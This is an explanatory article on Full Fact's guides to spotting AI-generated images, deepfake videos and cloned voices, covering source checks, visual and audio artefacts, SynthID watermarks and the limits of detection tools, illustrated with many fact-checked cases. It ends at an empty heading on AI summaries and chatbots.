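# Full Fact's advice on spotting AI-generated images, audio and video

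## What Full Fact publishes and the checks to make first

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims made by politicians, public institutions and the media, as well as pictures and videos that spread on social media. It dates from 2009, launched in 2010 under a cross-party group of trustees, and became a charity in 2014 after the Charity Commission rejected its first application. It has more than 40 staff, according to Full Fact's *Who we are*. It also runs training, campaigns for better laws on misinformation and builds AI tools that people in more than 40 countries have used.

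Full Fact's income in 2025 was £3,054,478. About a quarter came from Meta and Google, going by the larger payments listed in Full Fact's *Funding*. Meta's share is mostly a fee for checking Facebook posts, which Full Fact has done since January 2019. The charity says funders have no input into its editorial decisions, and it publishes work that is awkward for them. For example, Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's AI detector had flagged apparently real images as made or edited with AI.

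According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Its free guides are meant to let the public do some of this checking themselves. A few terms recur in them. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Full Fact uses "deepfake" for video or audio made with AI to mimic the face or voice of a person, usually a public figure. Some writers also use the word for still pictures, which Full Fact calls AI-generated images and covers in a separate guide. An artefact is an error that the software leaves in its output, such as an extra finger. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark that an AI tool adds to show where the item came from.

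### The guides and their upkeep

The guides are in the Misinformation Toolkit section of the website, which Full Fact offers as "simple practical tools anyone can use". Most of the toolkit is not about AI, and its index page, *Misinformation Toolkit*, also links to advice on opinion polls, crime stories, Covid-19 claims and war footage.

Full Fact's *How to spot AI-generated images* covers suspicious pictures. It is undated, but Full Fact's listing of articles places it shortly after the charity's check of a fake photograph of Julian Assange, which the fact-check database CIMPLE Explorer dates to 3 April 2023. *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023), published on 20 December that year, covers clips and recordings. Both guides are for people with no technical training. In *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025), published on 11 April 2025, a Full Fact staff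 member explains how professional fact checkers look for signs of AI and why their verdicts so often read "likely" or "almost certainly" AI. The article was part of a campaign to promote the charity's work, and it refers readers to the two older guides for more tips.

Full Fact promised regular updates in both of its 2023 guides, but there is little sign of them. In November 2026 the image guide still introduced its subject as pictures from "apps like Midjourney or DALL-E 2", the latter an OpenAI image generator from 2022, and still called Donald Trump a former president. In June 2026 the deepfake guide bore only its original date and used "this year" to mean 2023. Full Fact does label revisions elsewhere, as in *How to spot misleading images online* (2020), which is marked as updated on 6 April 2023. The charity may have made small unmarked changes to the 2023 guides, but it seems mostly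 to have added new articles and left the old ones as they were. Someone who finds the image guide through a search engine therefore gets advice from 2023 with no date on it. This is a real problem for the passages about fingers and teeth, but it matters much less for the checks that follow.

### Checks that do not depend on spotting errors

Full Fact's most general advice is a set of three questions in Full Fact's *Getting started with the Misinformation Toolkit*.

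The first question is "Where's it from?" A source the reader already trusts is the safest. Full Fact suggests reading an unfamiliar source's "about" page and asking why it is sharing the story, or searching for a source if none is given. Imitations of real news sites tend to have odd web addresses, bad spelling or clumsy layouts. On social media, the account's handle should match its display name.

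With the question "What's missing?", Full Fact asks readers to read past the headline and look for pictures, numbers and quotations presented without their source or context. A real photograph with a false date or caption misleads just as much as a fake one. Full Fact also advises checking what trusted news sites and fact checkers are reporting and, in an emergency, looking for information from the official emergency services.

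The last question, "How do you feel?", is about the reader's reaction to a post. Posts that make people angry or worried get clicks, and so do posts that give them hope, which is how miracle cures spread. Full Fact advises anyone worked up by a post to stop and think about how to check it before sharing, and to consider that it may be a joke.

None of the three is about whether AI was involved, which is a strength because much of what misleads people online is made without it. In November 2026, Full Fact's homepage featured a video of stationary ships, supposedly in the Strait of Hormuz, that someone had filmed from a plane near Chittagong airport in Bangladesh. A reader who checked that clip frame by frame for signs of AI would have found nothing wrong and might have believed the caption.

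**Is the scene plausible?** This is the first check in the image guide. For example, Full Fact says it is "not impossible" that President Macron would have been caught up in the crowds at a Paris protest, but that it seems unlikely. Plausibility can only suggest how closely to examine an image, because it can mislead in both directions. A real photograph of Pope Francis signing a Lamborghini, a gift that later went to auction for charity, looks like a prank. Full Fact's *Viral image of Pope Francis addressing crowds is AI generated* covers a fake picture of a real event, the 2023 World Youth Day ceremony in Lisbon, which drew around half a million young people. Several of the posts sharing the picture quoted the Pope's actual address.

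A reverse image search can help show where a picture first appeared. The reader submits the picture to a tool such as Google's or Yandex's, which returns pages where the same picture, or one like it, has appeared. The oldest result is usually the most useful, and may include a different caption or a remark from the person who made the picture. For video, Full Fact advises searching with screenshots of key moments, and also searching by keyword for the original footage.

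Searching for the source works best on doctored material, because it has an original. When a picture spread of the Conservative politician Suella Braverman apparently looking at a model of Auschwitz, Full Fact found the two photographs that someone had combined, which settled the matter. Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (2026) covers a clip of Barack Obama whose editor had spliced parts of a real speech to change its meaning, and the full speech is available for comparison. A wholly generated picture has no original, so a search can at most find the first post, and the judgement then depends on who posted it and what they said. Search tools also miss a lot, especially private messages, so the oldest copy they return may not be the first.

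Full Fact suggests a keyword search for other pictures of the same event. When a politician or celebrity does something unexpected in public, several people will usually photograph it from slightly different positions. The check is of little use for anything that happened behind closed doors or in front of one witness.

**Has anyone reliable reported it, or the people concerned confirmed it?** Full Fact treats a striking picture that is circulating only on social media as a warning sign. Sometimes the people concerned settle the matter. *Viral image of Ian Huntley in hospital is fake* reports that the Ministry of Justice told Full Fact a graphic picture of the murderer was not real. *Viral video of celebrities wearing t-shirts protesting against Kanye West* covers a clip that used the actor Scarlett Johansson's likeness, which she disowned in a statement.

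A lack of other reports is weaker evidence of a fake than a denial is. A genuine scoop may have only one source, and a bystander's real photograph may be only on social media for the first hour. A denial can also be dishonest, because a politician recorded saying something shameful has a strong reason to call the recording fake.

Confirmation from the person pictured can also mislead, because people sometimes share fake images of themselves. Full Fact gives an example from March 2023, when Trump posted a picture of himself kneeling in prayer on his own network, Truth Social, without explanation. The picture was AI-generated, as NDTV reported in *Donald Trump Shares Fake AI-Generated Image Of Himself Amid Arrest Speculations*. Three years later, when Trump was president again, Camino Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself* that he had posted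 an AI-generated picture in which he appeared to heal a sick man with glowing hands, and had deleted it the next day.

### The Pope, Julian Assange and Hannah Arendt

The picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat went viral on Saturday 25 March 2023. The science presenter Hank Green polled his followers about it, and nearly half of the 240,000 who answered had been fooled, according to Poynter (2023), a US journalism institute. Green's followers are not a representative sample of the public.

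The three questions would not have stopped most of them. The picture is funny and seems harmless, so it doesn't arouse suspicion. Asking whether it is plausible doesn't settle the matter, since popes have dressed extravagantly before and some posts set the picture beside the genuine one with the Lamborghini. Searching for the earliest copy gives the answer. Thompson (2023), in *'Pope Drip' Image Is NOT Real*, traced the picture to a post of 24 March on r/midjourney, a Reddit forum for work made with the image generator Midjourney, where anyone who saw it knew it was AI-generated. That context was sometimes lost as the picture spread. Many of the posts described in Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* made clear that the pictures were not real, but others did not.

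The check for other angles gave a less clear result. Full Fact searched for more pictures of the Pope in the coat and found only one in which the coat and crucifix had exactly the same colour and design, which counted against the image being real. But other views did exist, since the original post was, as Snopes noted, a gallery of four images, all of them generated. Finding a second angle is therefore not enough. The details also have to match, and a generator that could keep them consistent between pictures would pass that test too.

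The picture of Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, appeared a few days later. It showed him haggard in Belmarsh prison in London, where he was being held while he fought extradition to the United States, so the scene was plausible. The question about feelings is more useful here, because the post told readers that they "absolutely MUST free Julian Assange" and that he did not have another year. The picture's maker later said he had designed it "to evoke a visceral response".

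Full Fact also cited Guillaume Brossard, co-founder of the French site Hoaxbuster, who had pointed out that Assange's wife and close allies were active on Twitter but had not shared the picture, which would have been strange if it were a real leak. The picture also bore the words "photo property of 'E'". A Google search led to a Twitter user who had posted it on 30 March and had called himself E on other pictures that looked AI-generated. He later told the German newspaper Bild that he had made it with Midjourney. He told Lead Stories (2023), a US fact-checking site, that he had added the lettering partly so that people would understand where the picture came from. Full Fact stated without qualification that the image "was created using AI".

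The picture kept spreading despite the lettering and the verdict. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that the Russian Embassy in Kenya had posted it from its official account. According to SEE Check's *Viral Image of Julian Assange Mistreated in Jail Actually Created by AI*, the picture also reappeared with a caption dating it to February 2024, but a search on TinEye, another reverse image tool, showed copies from April 2023. The date of an older copy was therefore enough to tell a reader that the caption was false.

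The Arendt case is in some ways harder. Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026), published on 30 November, concerns a widely shared clip in which the philosopher appears to lecture on totalitarianism. Full Fact concludes that the video is AI-generated. Arendt wrote a famous book on the subject, *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, and the script paraphrases her published work, so a reader who looked up the ideas would find that they were more or less hers. She died in 1975 and cannot disown the clip. The remaining check is where it came from. A filmed lecture ought to have a date, a place and an archive that holds the footage, and a quotation ought to have a page number. The clip's creator had described the script as "a dramatized synthesis in her voice — not a direct quotation". The practical harm is that people will quote sentences Arendt never wrote.

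### Why these checks should last

Full Fact warned in both of its 2023 guides that advice about visible errors goes out of date quickly. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the charity that his team often finds artefacts that an updated model has corrected months later. By July 2026, the expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* was saying that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. Old advice can then mislead people. A contributor to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, watched an experienced fact checker declare an AI image authentic because the hand had five fingers.

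A better image generator changes how a picture looks, but it doesn't affect where the picture first appeared, whether other people were there with phones, or what the Ministry of Justice will say when someone calls. Those facts lie outside the file, so a deceiver has to fake them separately by planting older copies, inventing witnesses or fooling a newsroom. That is possible, and AI makes some of it easier, but it takes more effort than typing a prompt.

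Searching for the source is less useful when the maker hides what they did. In all three of these cases the maker had been open about it, whether in a Midjourney forum, an interview with Bild or a note about a script. Someone who sets out to deceive will post from a new account and admit nothing. The search then ends at a stranger's first upload, and the reader has only the picture itself to go on.

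## Signs of AI in pictures, video and sound

When a search for the source finds nothing, the next step in Full Fact's guides is to look for artefacts in the item itself. Most artefacts arise because a generator composes a picture from shapes and textures that are likely to appear together, based on the very large number of pictures it learned from. It has no step to check that a man has two legs or that a rifle fires from only one end. *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, published by the research group AI Forensics in March 2026, describes this method as "grounded solely in probability rather than the laws of physics".

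### Pictures

The best-known sign is a hand with the wrong number of fingers. Generators make this mistake because fingers bend, overlap and disappear behind objects, so the number in view varies between photographs, and a finger usually appears next to another finger. The image guide gives the example of a set of party pictures made with Midjourney in January 2023. They were very convincing until one counted the fingers, some of which floated in mid-air. Zooming in also showed far too many teeth. An extra finger is strong evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Full Fact warned in 2023 that a hand with five fingers is almost no evidence that a picture is real, because generators sometimes got hands right even then.

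In AI-generated images, clothes and objects can change partway across or merge, because the software makes each area fit its surroundings without working from a real object. In the Assange picture, the sleeve changed colour although it seemed to be part of a single garment, and the hair at the side of his head looked drawn on. The picture of the Pope showed him holding a coffee cup by its lid, and half the chain of his crucifix was missing. None of these signs is conclusive, because bad light and heavy compression produce similar oddities in real photographs. Full Fact therefore looks for several inconsistencies together.

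Many AI pictures also have a gloss, like a cartoon filter. Henry Ajder, a specialist in synthetic media, told the Washington Post that the software smooths faces "a bit too much". Real skin has pores and blemishes that differ from person to person, and software that favours likely results tends to lose them. This is probably the weakest of the signs. Social media filters also smooth real faces, and AI Forensics says it is an overstatement that AI pictures have a particular style, since users can ask for the look of an early film or a home video.

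A picture can also lose its gloss after it is made. Full Fact's *Image supposedly showing Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein on private jet* concerns a fake that has been online since at least May 2023. Older, sharper copies have the gloss and a warped face in the background. Later copies look like an old print, probably because someone used an ageing filter to hide the signs of AI, but Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, still has a third leg. It therefore helps to find the largest and earliest copy of a picture before examining it.

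Writing in AI-generated pictures and video goes wrong because a slight error in shape can make a letter unrecognisable, whereas a slightly misshapen leaf still looks like a leaf. A fake picture of Prince Harry with a McDonald's bag had the right logo but nonsense words. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes a video with a convincing Mayo Clinic logo above a sign that read "Mayo Cliniric Medical". Correct text is little evidence that a picture is real, because anyone can add lettering to an AI picture afterwards with ordinary editing software.

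Full Fact's *Image of young Donald Trump on sofa with Jeffrey Epstein is fake* covers a picture that is easy to believe at first, because genuine photographs and footage of the two men together exist and the image imitates archive film. The April 2025 guide says that when its writer opened the image on a computer, their partner only asked when it was from. But Epstein has no legs, and a patch of what looks like flesh appears on his left shoulder where the sleeve should be. One woman's arms are far too long, and so are another's legs. Crowded sofas are hard for AI to generate because limbs overlap, and each has to continue correctly where it emerges from behind someone else. The patch on the shoulder is stronger evidence of a fake than the missing legs, which could be out of sight in a real photograph.

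In October 2024 a picture spread of four Israeli soldiers, hands behind their backs, whom Hezbollah had supposedly captured in southern Lebanon. Someone had blurred the hands, and Hany Farid suspected that this was to hide the generator's mistakes. A reader who knew only to check the fingers would have had nothing to count, but other errors were still visible. According to Full Fact's *Image supposedly showing Israeli soldiers taken prisoner by Hezbollah almost certainly AI-generated* (2024), one man's foot stretched into the rocks, another's feet stopped halfway to the toes, and a rifle on the ground had a barrel at each end. Farid also pointed to garbled text on the men's backs and physically inconsistent shadows.

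Full Fact still wrote "almost certainly". A rifle with two barrels shows that the picture is not an untouched photograph, but it doesn't strictly show whether AI or a person using editing software produced it.

### Video

Full Fact divides deepfake videos of people into three types. A face-swap puts one person's face on footage of someone else, as in a clip of the actor Jennifer Lawrence with Steve Buscemi's face. A lip-sync changes only the mouth in real footage of a person, to match new words from a voice clone or an impersonator. A puppet-master deepfake animates the entire head.

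The type of deepfake matters because a check is useful only on a part of the picture that isn't really the person's. The guide links face shape to puppet-master deepfakes and lip shapes to lip-syncs. The other pairings of check and type below follow from what each method replaces.

| Check | Types it can catch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape and ears | Puppet-master, and some face-swaps | The head is artificial or belongs to someone else |
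| Expressions and mannerisms | Face-swap, puppet-master | The movements come from a performer or from software |
| Eyes pointing different ways in a paused frame | Face-swap, puppet-master | A lip-sync leaves the real eyes alone |
| Glitches at quarter speed when the head turns | Mainly face-swap and puppet-master | The artificial face slips out of place |
| Lips that stay open on M, B or P | Lip-sync | The software has to fit a new mouth to new words |

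The advice on face shape comes from Chris Ume, the visual effects artist who made a well-known series of parody videos of a young Tom Cruise. Ume suggests comparing the video with real pictures of the person, and says ears are especially hard to fake. Full Fact's claim that comparing face shapes won't expose a face-swap seems too broad. The guide classes the Cruise videos as puppet-master deepfakes, but describes them as Cruise's face laid over a lookalike whose ears Ume left unchanged. That is a face-swap by the guide's own definition, and the ears reveal it. Comparing face shapes doesn't help with a lip-sync, because the head really is that person's.

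Farid calls habits of movement "soft biometrics", such as the way Barack Obama lifted his head and frowned slightly as he said "Hi everybody" in his weekly addresses. A missing habit can expose a human impersonator as well as a deepfake, but only to a viewer who knows the person well. It is easier to pause the video several times and check whether the eyes are aligned, though a real person may have a squint.

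Deepfakes are most convincing when the face points straight at the camera. When the face turns or a hand passes in front of it, the software has only a partial view and may fail to track it. In one of the Cruise clips, a glitch appears in his eye as he turns back to the camera. It is barely visible at normal speed but clear at 0.25 speed on YouTube.

The lip check has the firmest physical basis. Everyone except ventriloquists has to close their lips to make the sound of an M, B or P. The closure is brief, and lip-sync software sometimes misses it. Farid showed slowed-down clips of Donald Trump saying "I'm", in which the lips closed fully on the M in the real clip but not in the fake. He found such a mismatch in about a third of the cases he had looked at, but that figure dates from 2023 or earlier, and newer software probably makes the mistake less often. If a speaker's lips stay open on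 several of these sounds, and the sound and picture are otherwise in step, the clip is very likely fake. Lips that close every time are only weak evidence that a clip is real.

Full Fact's investigation *Revealed* (5 December 2025) shows how convincing altered footage can be. Professor David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, had spoken at a conference about health inequality between north and south. Someone altered the footage so that he appeared to talk about "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of menopause, and recommend a supplement. The video had more than 365,000 views by the time TikTok banned the account. A friend's wife almost believed it until her daughter told her it was fake.

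The footage was really of him, so comparing his ears with other pictures would have made the video look more genuine. The better clue was that he isn't a menopause expert, which anyone could have looked up. The same account had posted a much cruder fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich, in which she switched between American and British accents.

The guide's three types don't include video that AI generates from scratch or from a single still image. Full Fact's *Video of ‘anti-fascists’ being attacked is AI deepfake of Portsmouth protest* describes a clip made from a still image dating from September 2024. Comparing ears or mannerisms doesn't help with a street scene full of strangers, and Full Fact's checks now repeatedly describe this kind of fake.

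### Sound

Audio has the fewest signs to check, because there are no hands, ears or lettering to examine and no lips to compare with the words. Full Fact's advice on audio relies largely on Mike Russell, an audio producer with more than 25 years' experience, who suggests listening for odd pronunciation, robotic patches, unnatural pauses and changes in the background noise.

The clearest example is a clip in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, appeared to endorse an investment scheme. Full Fact found that the clip's maker had apparently put a clone of his voice over his real 2023 New Year address. The voice kept saying "pounds 35,000". Speech software works from a written script, where the pound sign comes before the number, and this software evidently didn't reverse the order as a human reader would. A maker can fix this error by typing "pounds" after the number.

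Russell gives the example of a southern speaker whose accent shifts when they suddenly say "path" as a northerner would. This may happen because the software has learned from both southern and northern speakers. Background noise can change abruptly if someone has added it separately or joined several pieces of audio together. All of these signs also occur in genuine recordings, since people pause oddly, phones suppress noise and editors make cuts. A recording of a human impersonator contains no AI artefacts.

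Experts often can't tell whether a clip is real either. Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* reports that Russell analysed a recording of Starmer apparently abusing his staff and found no glitches. Some of his tests suggested it was real, but he could make extremely realistic samples of Starmer's voice himself, and he concluded it was "impossible to confirm 100%" either way. Another clip, in which Starmer seemed to insult Liverpool, had conference noise mixed in. Logically Facts' *Starmer Liverpool audio reshared ahead of the U.K. election* reports that Dominic Lees of the University of Reading said this made the voice difficult to analyse.

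Fake speech is easier to detect when it comes with video. Full Fact's *Keir Starmer video calling some Savile claims ‘slightly frivolous’ is deepfake* describes a clip in which the mouth movements were visibly wrong, but experts convened by the human rights group WITNESS found the evidence from the audio inconclusive. The same words released only as audio would have been much harder to disprove.

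### A cloned voice on the telephone

Full Fact notes that scammers who imitate a friend or relative to ask for money rely on fear to make the victim overlook inconsistencies. It doesn't say how to handle such a call. Listening for artefacts is a poor method because the victim is frightened, the line may be bad and there is nothing to replay. Friends Against Scams, a National Trading Standards initiative, warns that a few seconds of audio from an online video are enough to clone a voice.

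Official UK advice avoids judging the voice at all. Put together, it comes to four steps:

1. Agree a safe phrase with family and close friends beforehand, and tell nobody else. If a caller claims to be one of them and can't give it, Report Fraud, the police reporting service, says to hang up immediately.
2. Hang up on any call that seems suspicious or applies pressure. The number on the screen is not proof of who is calling.
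3. Ring the person back on their usual number, as Police Scotland's *Voice cloning scams* advises. Friends Against Scams recommends using a different phone if possible, because criminals can sometimes keep the first line open.
4. For a call supposedly from a bank, dial 159 to reach the real one. Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot phone fraud*, from the government's campaign, also asks people to report scam calls by texting 7726 with the word "Call" and the caller's number.

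Ringing back is the most useful step because it works however good the voice clone is. It is hardest to do when the scam involves a voice crying or screaming and someone demanding money for the relative's safe return. A safe phrase is some help then, if the family has already agreed on one.

None of this protects people whose own voice criminals clone, because they never hear the fake. Friends Against Scams' *New AI voice cloning scam to look out for* describes callers who pose as researchers for a "lifestyle survey", collect personal and financial details, and then use a copy of the victim's voice to set up direct debits by phone. People can defend against this by refusing the survey and checking their bank statements for payments that shouldn't be there.

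### Which signs remain in 2026

Two checks from late November 2026 show that AI-generated videos can still contain visible errors. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covers a video of a large crowd marching with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags while a man says the mainstream media won't show it. 林 (2026), in *英國大規模抗議影片瘋傳 查核證實全由 AI 生成造假*, a Taiwanese news report on the check, lists the errors as garbled placards, distorted faces and marchers who walked backwards. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026), published three days later, covers a video about residents who had supposedly put up flags in support of a pensioner. Some of the flags had an incorrect St George's Cross, which should be a plain red cross on white, and the sound had glitches.

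Other Full Fact checks from the autumn found similar errors. *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) describes protesters who suddenly appeared or vanished into the people next to them. *AI-generated video of England flag hung on building works shared online* (2026) mentions nonsense text, and body parts that merged into the structures around them. These scenes are difficult to generate because dozens of small faces, signs and flags have to stay the same from frame to frame while they move and pass behind each other. Flags are particularly useful to check because anyone can look up the correct design.

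These cases don't show how common such errors are, because fact checkers are more likely to catch a clip that has them and may never publish a check on a flawless fake.

The 2026 guides partly disagree about which signs have faded. *Fact check* (2026), which the German broadcaster DW revised in August, says that AI tools no longer routinely produce public figures with four fingers, too many teeth or unnatural proportions. It advises zooming in on the background for distorted objects and gibberish text instead. Five months earlier, AI Forensics said that wrong fingers and limbs still appear with newer models. Both can be right, because DW is writing about still pictures and several of AI Forensics' examples show hands that melt or lose fingers as they move. AI Forensics also shows a bracelet that becomes a smartwatch and then a bracelet again, and a person who forms out of noise in the background.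 It recommends watching frame by frame, since many of these errors last a fraction of a second.

A glossy look is now mainly a sign of low-effort material. Garbled text has become rarer but is still worth looking for. Slowing a video down and watching the edges of the crowd is probably the most productive check, though most viewers don't do it. Full Fact's *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake* found clearly visible morphed faces and garbled signs, along with hundreds of comments from people who believed the march was real.

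Some fakes show few signs of AI because nearly all of the picture is real. DW gives the example of a real broadcast image from the 2026 World Cup in which someone used an OpenAI tool to replace one fan with an Adolf Hitler lookalike. A reader who checked the stands, the text and the other faces would find nothing wrong.

In February 2026, a picture of Epstein with his arm around Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, spread with no obvious errors in the hands or bodies. Full Fact's *No evidence viral image of Epstein and Farage is real* (2026) says that the clumsier mistakes are "becoming rarer". The evidence against this picture was subtler. Epstein's ear didn't match real photographs, and the camera flash spilled beyond the frame of a mirror. Farid noticed that the shadow of Farage's head on the back wall was too small for the distance. Height was the only clue that didn't need a trained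 eye. Epstein was 6ft tall and Farage is reportedly 5ft 8in, but their heads were almost level in the picture.

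## Watermarks, detection tools and how reliably people spot fakes

Few people would have noticed the wrong shadow in the picture of Epstein and Farage. An AI-generated picture without obvious errors may still carry a watermark from the software that made it, and checking for one takes less skill than studying shadows.

### Visible and hidden watermarks

Some AI tools put a visible logo on what they make. When Full Fact wrote its April 2025 guide, these included Grok, the chatbot built into X, and the free versions of some video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora. Full Fact had used logos like these to expose fakes about the Myanmar earthquake and protests in Turkey. A logo is strong evidence that AI made the item, but a missing logo is only weak evidence that it's real, because anyone can crop a logo off and people who pay for a tool can often generate content without one.

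SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, is harder to remove. It is a signal in the image data, invisible to the eye but readable by Google's software, and it usually survives cropping, resizing and screenshots. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell that still had the watermark after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms. SynthID can also be embedded in sound, and Full Fact found it in both the picture and the crowd noise of a fake clip of a protest near the Library of Birmingham.

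The April 2025 guide's description of SynthID as a mark for Google's own AI products is out of date. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use it. Apple's models are due to follow "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). Checking has also become easier. In early 2025 Full Fact relied on a label in Google's image search. Google added a checker to its Gemini chatbot at the end of that year, and on 7 October 2026 it opened SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can upload an image or video.

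If the site finds a watermark, a participating tool probably made or edited the item. Google told Full Fact that the watermark can't show which. A holiday photograph edited with AI to remove a litter bin could therefore get the same result as an entirely AI-generated scene.

An item may still be AI-generated if the site finds no watermark. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested the site with a picture made by Grok, which doesn't use SynthID. The site reported no watermark and added that the picture might have been made by a company outside the scheme, or by a partner before it joined. This was accurate, but Novak expects many people to stop at "not detected" and conclude that the picture is real.

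Gemini is a less reliable way to run the same check, because a chatbot writes up the result:

- It can mix up files. Lead Stories (2026) found in July that Gemini seemed to keep returning the result for the first image or video in a chat, even after the user had uploaded another. Starting a new chat for each file should avoid this.
- It can contradict itself. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that its answers changed when journalists asked about a doctored picture of an activist in tears, which the White House had posted.
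- It can add false details to a correct result. Novak uploaded a Gemini-made picture of Donald Trump on a golf course with a Texan politician and a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as artificial, then described a real photograph from March 2024 to which someone had supposedly added the mascot. Novak could find no such photograph.

Under the C2PA standard, a file carries provenance data, a record of how someone made and edited it. This record can be much more informative than a watermark, and it can help show that a photograph is genuine as well as expose a fake. For example, photos taken on Google's Pixel 10 phone include details of any edits and whether generative AI was involved. However, the record can disappear or change as a file moves between platforms, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. OpenAI puts both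 provenance data and a watermark in its images, so a copy that has lost its provenance data may still have the watermark.

### The masked men in the hospital

Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* (2025) shows how a watermark can be used alongside other evidence. In February 2025 a picture spread showing hooded and masked figures, some with axes, in a doorway with smashed glass. Posts on X said a gang had attacked an A&E department in Birmingham after the stabbing of a 16-year-old. Elon Musk shared one of the posts and asked "What happened here?" The story had some basis, because there had been a stabbing and West Midlands Police had at first said it was investigating reports of disorder at a hospital.

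Full Fact put the whole picture into Google Lens, Google's image search tool, and found the label "Made with Google AI" under "About this image". A Google spokesperson then confirmed that the picture contained a SynthID watermark. The picture also had visible errors, including badly formed eyes and a fire exit sign covered in meaningless shapes.

This didn't show what the picture had been before AI was used. Some people thought it was a still from the Batman film *The Dark Knight Rises*. Full Fact found no matching scene, but accepted that someone could have used AI to adapt an existing image. If the watermark had been the only evidence, someone determined to believe the picture could have argued that it was a real photograph of the attack, touched up with AI.

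After checking with officers who had attended, ambulance officials and hospital staff on duty, the police said there had been no disorder at any hospital in the city. The boy's family and others close to him had gathered at the hospital because they were worried about him. Full Fact needed the watermark to conclude that AI tools had edited or created the picture, and the police statement to conclude that it didn't show a real incident.

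### Five politicians' images

A watermark detector can also give a false alarm. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after SynthID.com opened, Full Fact published an investigation into Google's SynthID detector. The tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Full Fact sensibly calls the images "apparently real", since a politician's denial isn't proof. Both sides could also be partly right, because many photo apps now use AI for routine retouching, which a politician or an assistant may not think of as editing with AI. But Google's decision to change the tool suggests that it was at least partly at fault.

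In February the journalist Berg (2026) had already reported to Google that the detector was flagging authentic photographs after ordinary editing in Adobe Lightroom. Berg worried that careful professional photographs would attract suspicion while quick snapshots passed. One person's report and five images can't establish an error rate, but together they are a good reason to treat a positive result as strong evidence that still needs support, such as the original file from the camera or other people's photographs of the same event.

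Full Fact now relies quite heavily on the watermark. Its *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (September 2026) says the SynthID watermark on a picture of the home secretary "shows it was generated with OpenAI tools". Going by what Google told the charity in 2025, a watermark by itself shows only that an image was "made or edited" with such tools. The difference matters little for an obvious fake, but it would matter a lot for a real photograph that someone had brightened.

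### Detection tools

SynthID's detector looks for a signal that a company added on purpose. Most detection tools have no such signal to find, so they use patterns in the picture or sound to estimate how much an item resembles AI-made examples, often as a percentage.

In its December 2023 guide, Full Fact said it doesn't quote AI detection tools because "they just don't work consistently". It cited a free checker that had classed as AI-generated, apparently wrongly, a picture from the Israel-Gaza conflict that appeared to show a baby's burnt body. Hany Farid, who commented on that case, objected that nobody can properly explain the results of such tools. He argued that examiners have to run a series of tests and consider the image as a whole.

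The same guide quotes the audio producer Mike Russell, who says a detection tool may rate a clean clip from a voice generator as 98% likely to be fake. If someone adds background noise and adjusts the balance of high and low frequencies, the tool may then rate the clip as 98% likely to be human. A forger can do this in a few minutes, and ordinary recordings routinely go through similar processing.

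Full Fact took the same position in April 2025, saying it hadn't found detection tools reliable and didn't routinely use them. Since then, its practice seems to have changed only for watermarks.

More recent tests support that caution. The media ratings company NewsGuard audited five leading tools, and three of them frequently labelled real images as AI-generated, according to a summary in IDMO's *Audit*. In one case NewsGuard describes, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. The detection tool Hive rated it "likely to be AI-Generated" with 96.9% probability, and people shared the score as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit that blurred the background apparently caused the error.

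Even a fairly accurate detection tool can be wrong about half of the images it flags as AI-made. Suppose someone checks 100 AI-made images and 900 real ones with a tool that classifies 90% of each group correctly. The tool flags 90 of the AI-made images, but it also flags 10% of the real ones, which is another 90. A flagged image is then as likely to be real as AI-made.

The result depends on how common fakes are among the images people check. In the table, the imaginary tool stays the same and only the share of fakes changes.

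| AI-made images per 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

This is why it helps to trace an item before testing it. If a tool flags a news agency photograph credited to a named photographer, the flag is probably a mistake, but it deserves much more weight on a sensational picture from a week-old account. Checking with a second tool may help less than people expect, because a filter that caused an error in the first can easily cause one in the second.

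The imaginary tool is more reliable when it passes an image as real than when it flags one as AI-made. If 100 of every 1,000 images are fake, it passes 820, of which only 10 are AI-made. But this assumes that nobody has altered the fakes to get past the tool, which people trying to deceive have good reason to do.

### AI summaries and chatbots

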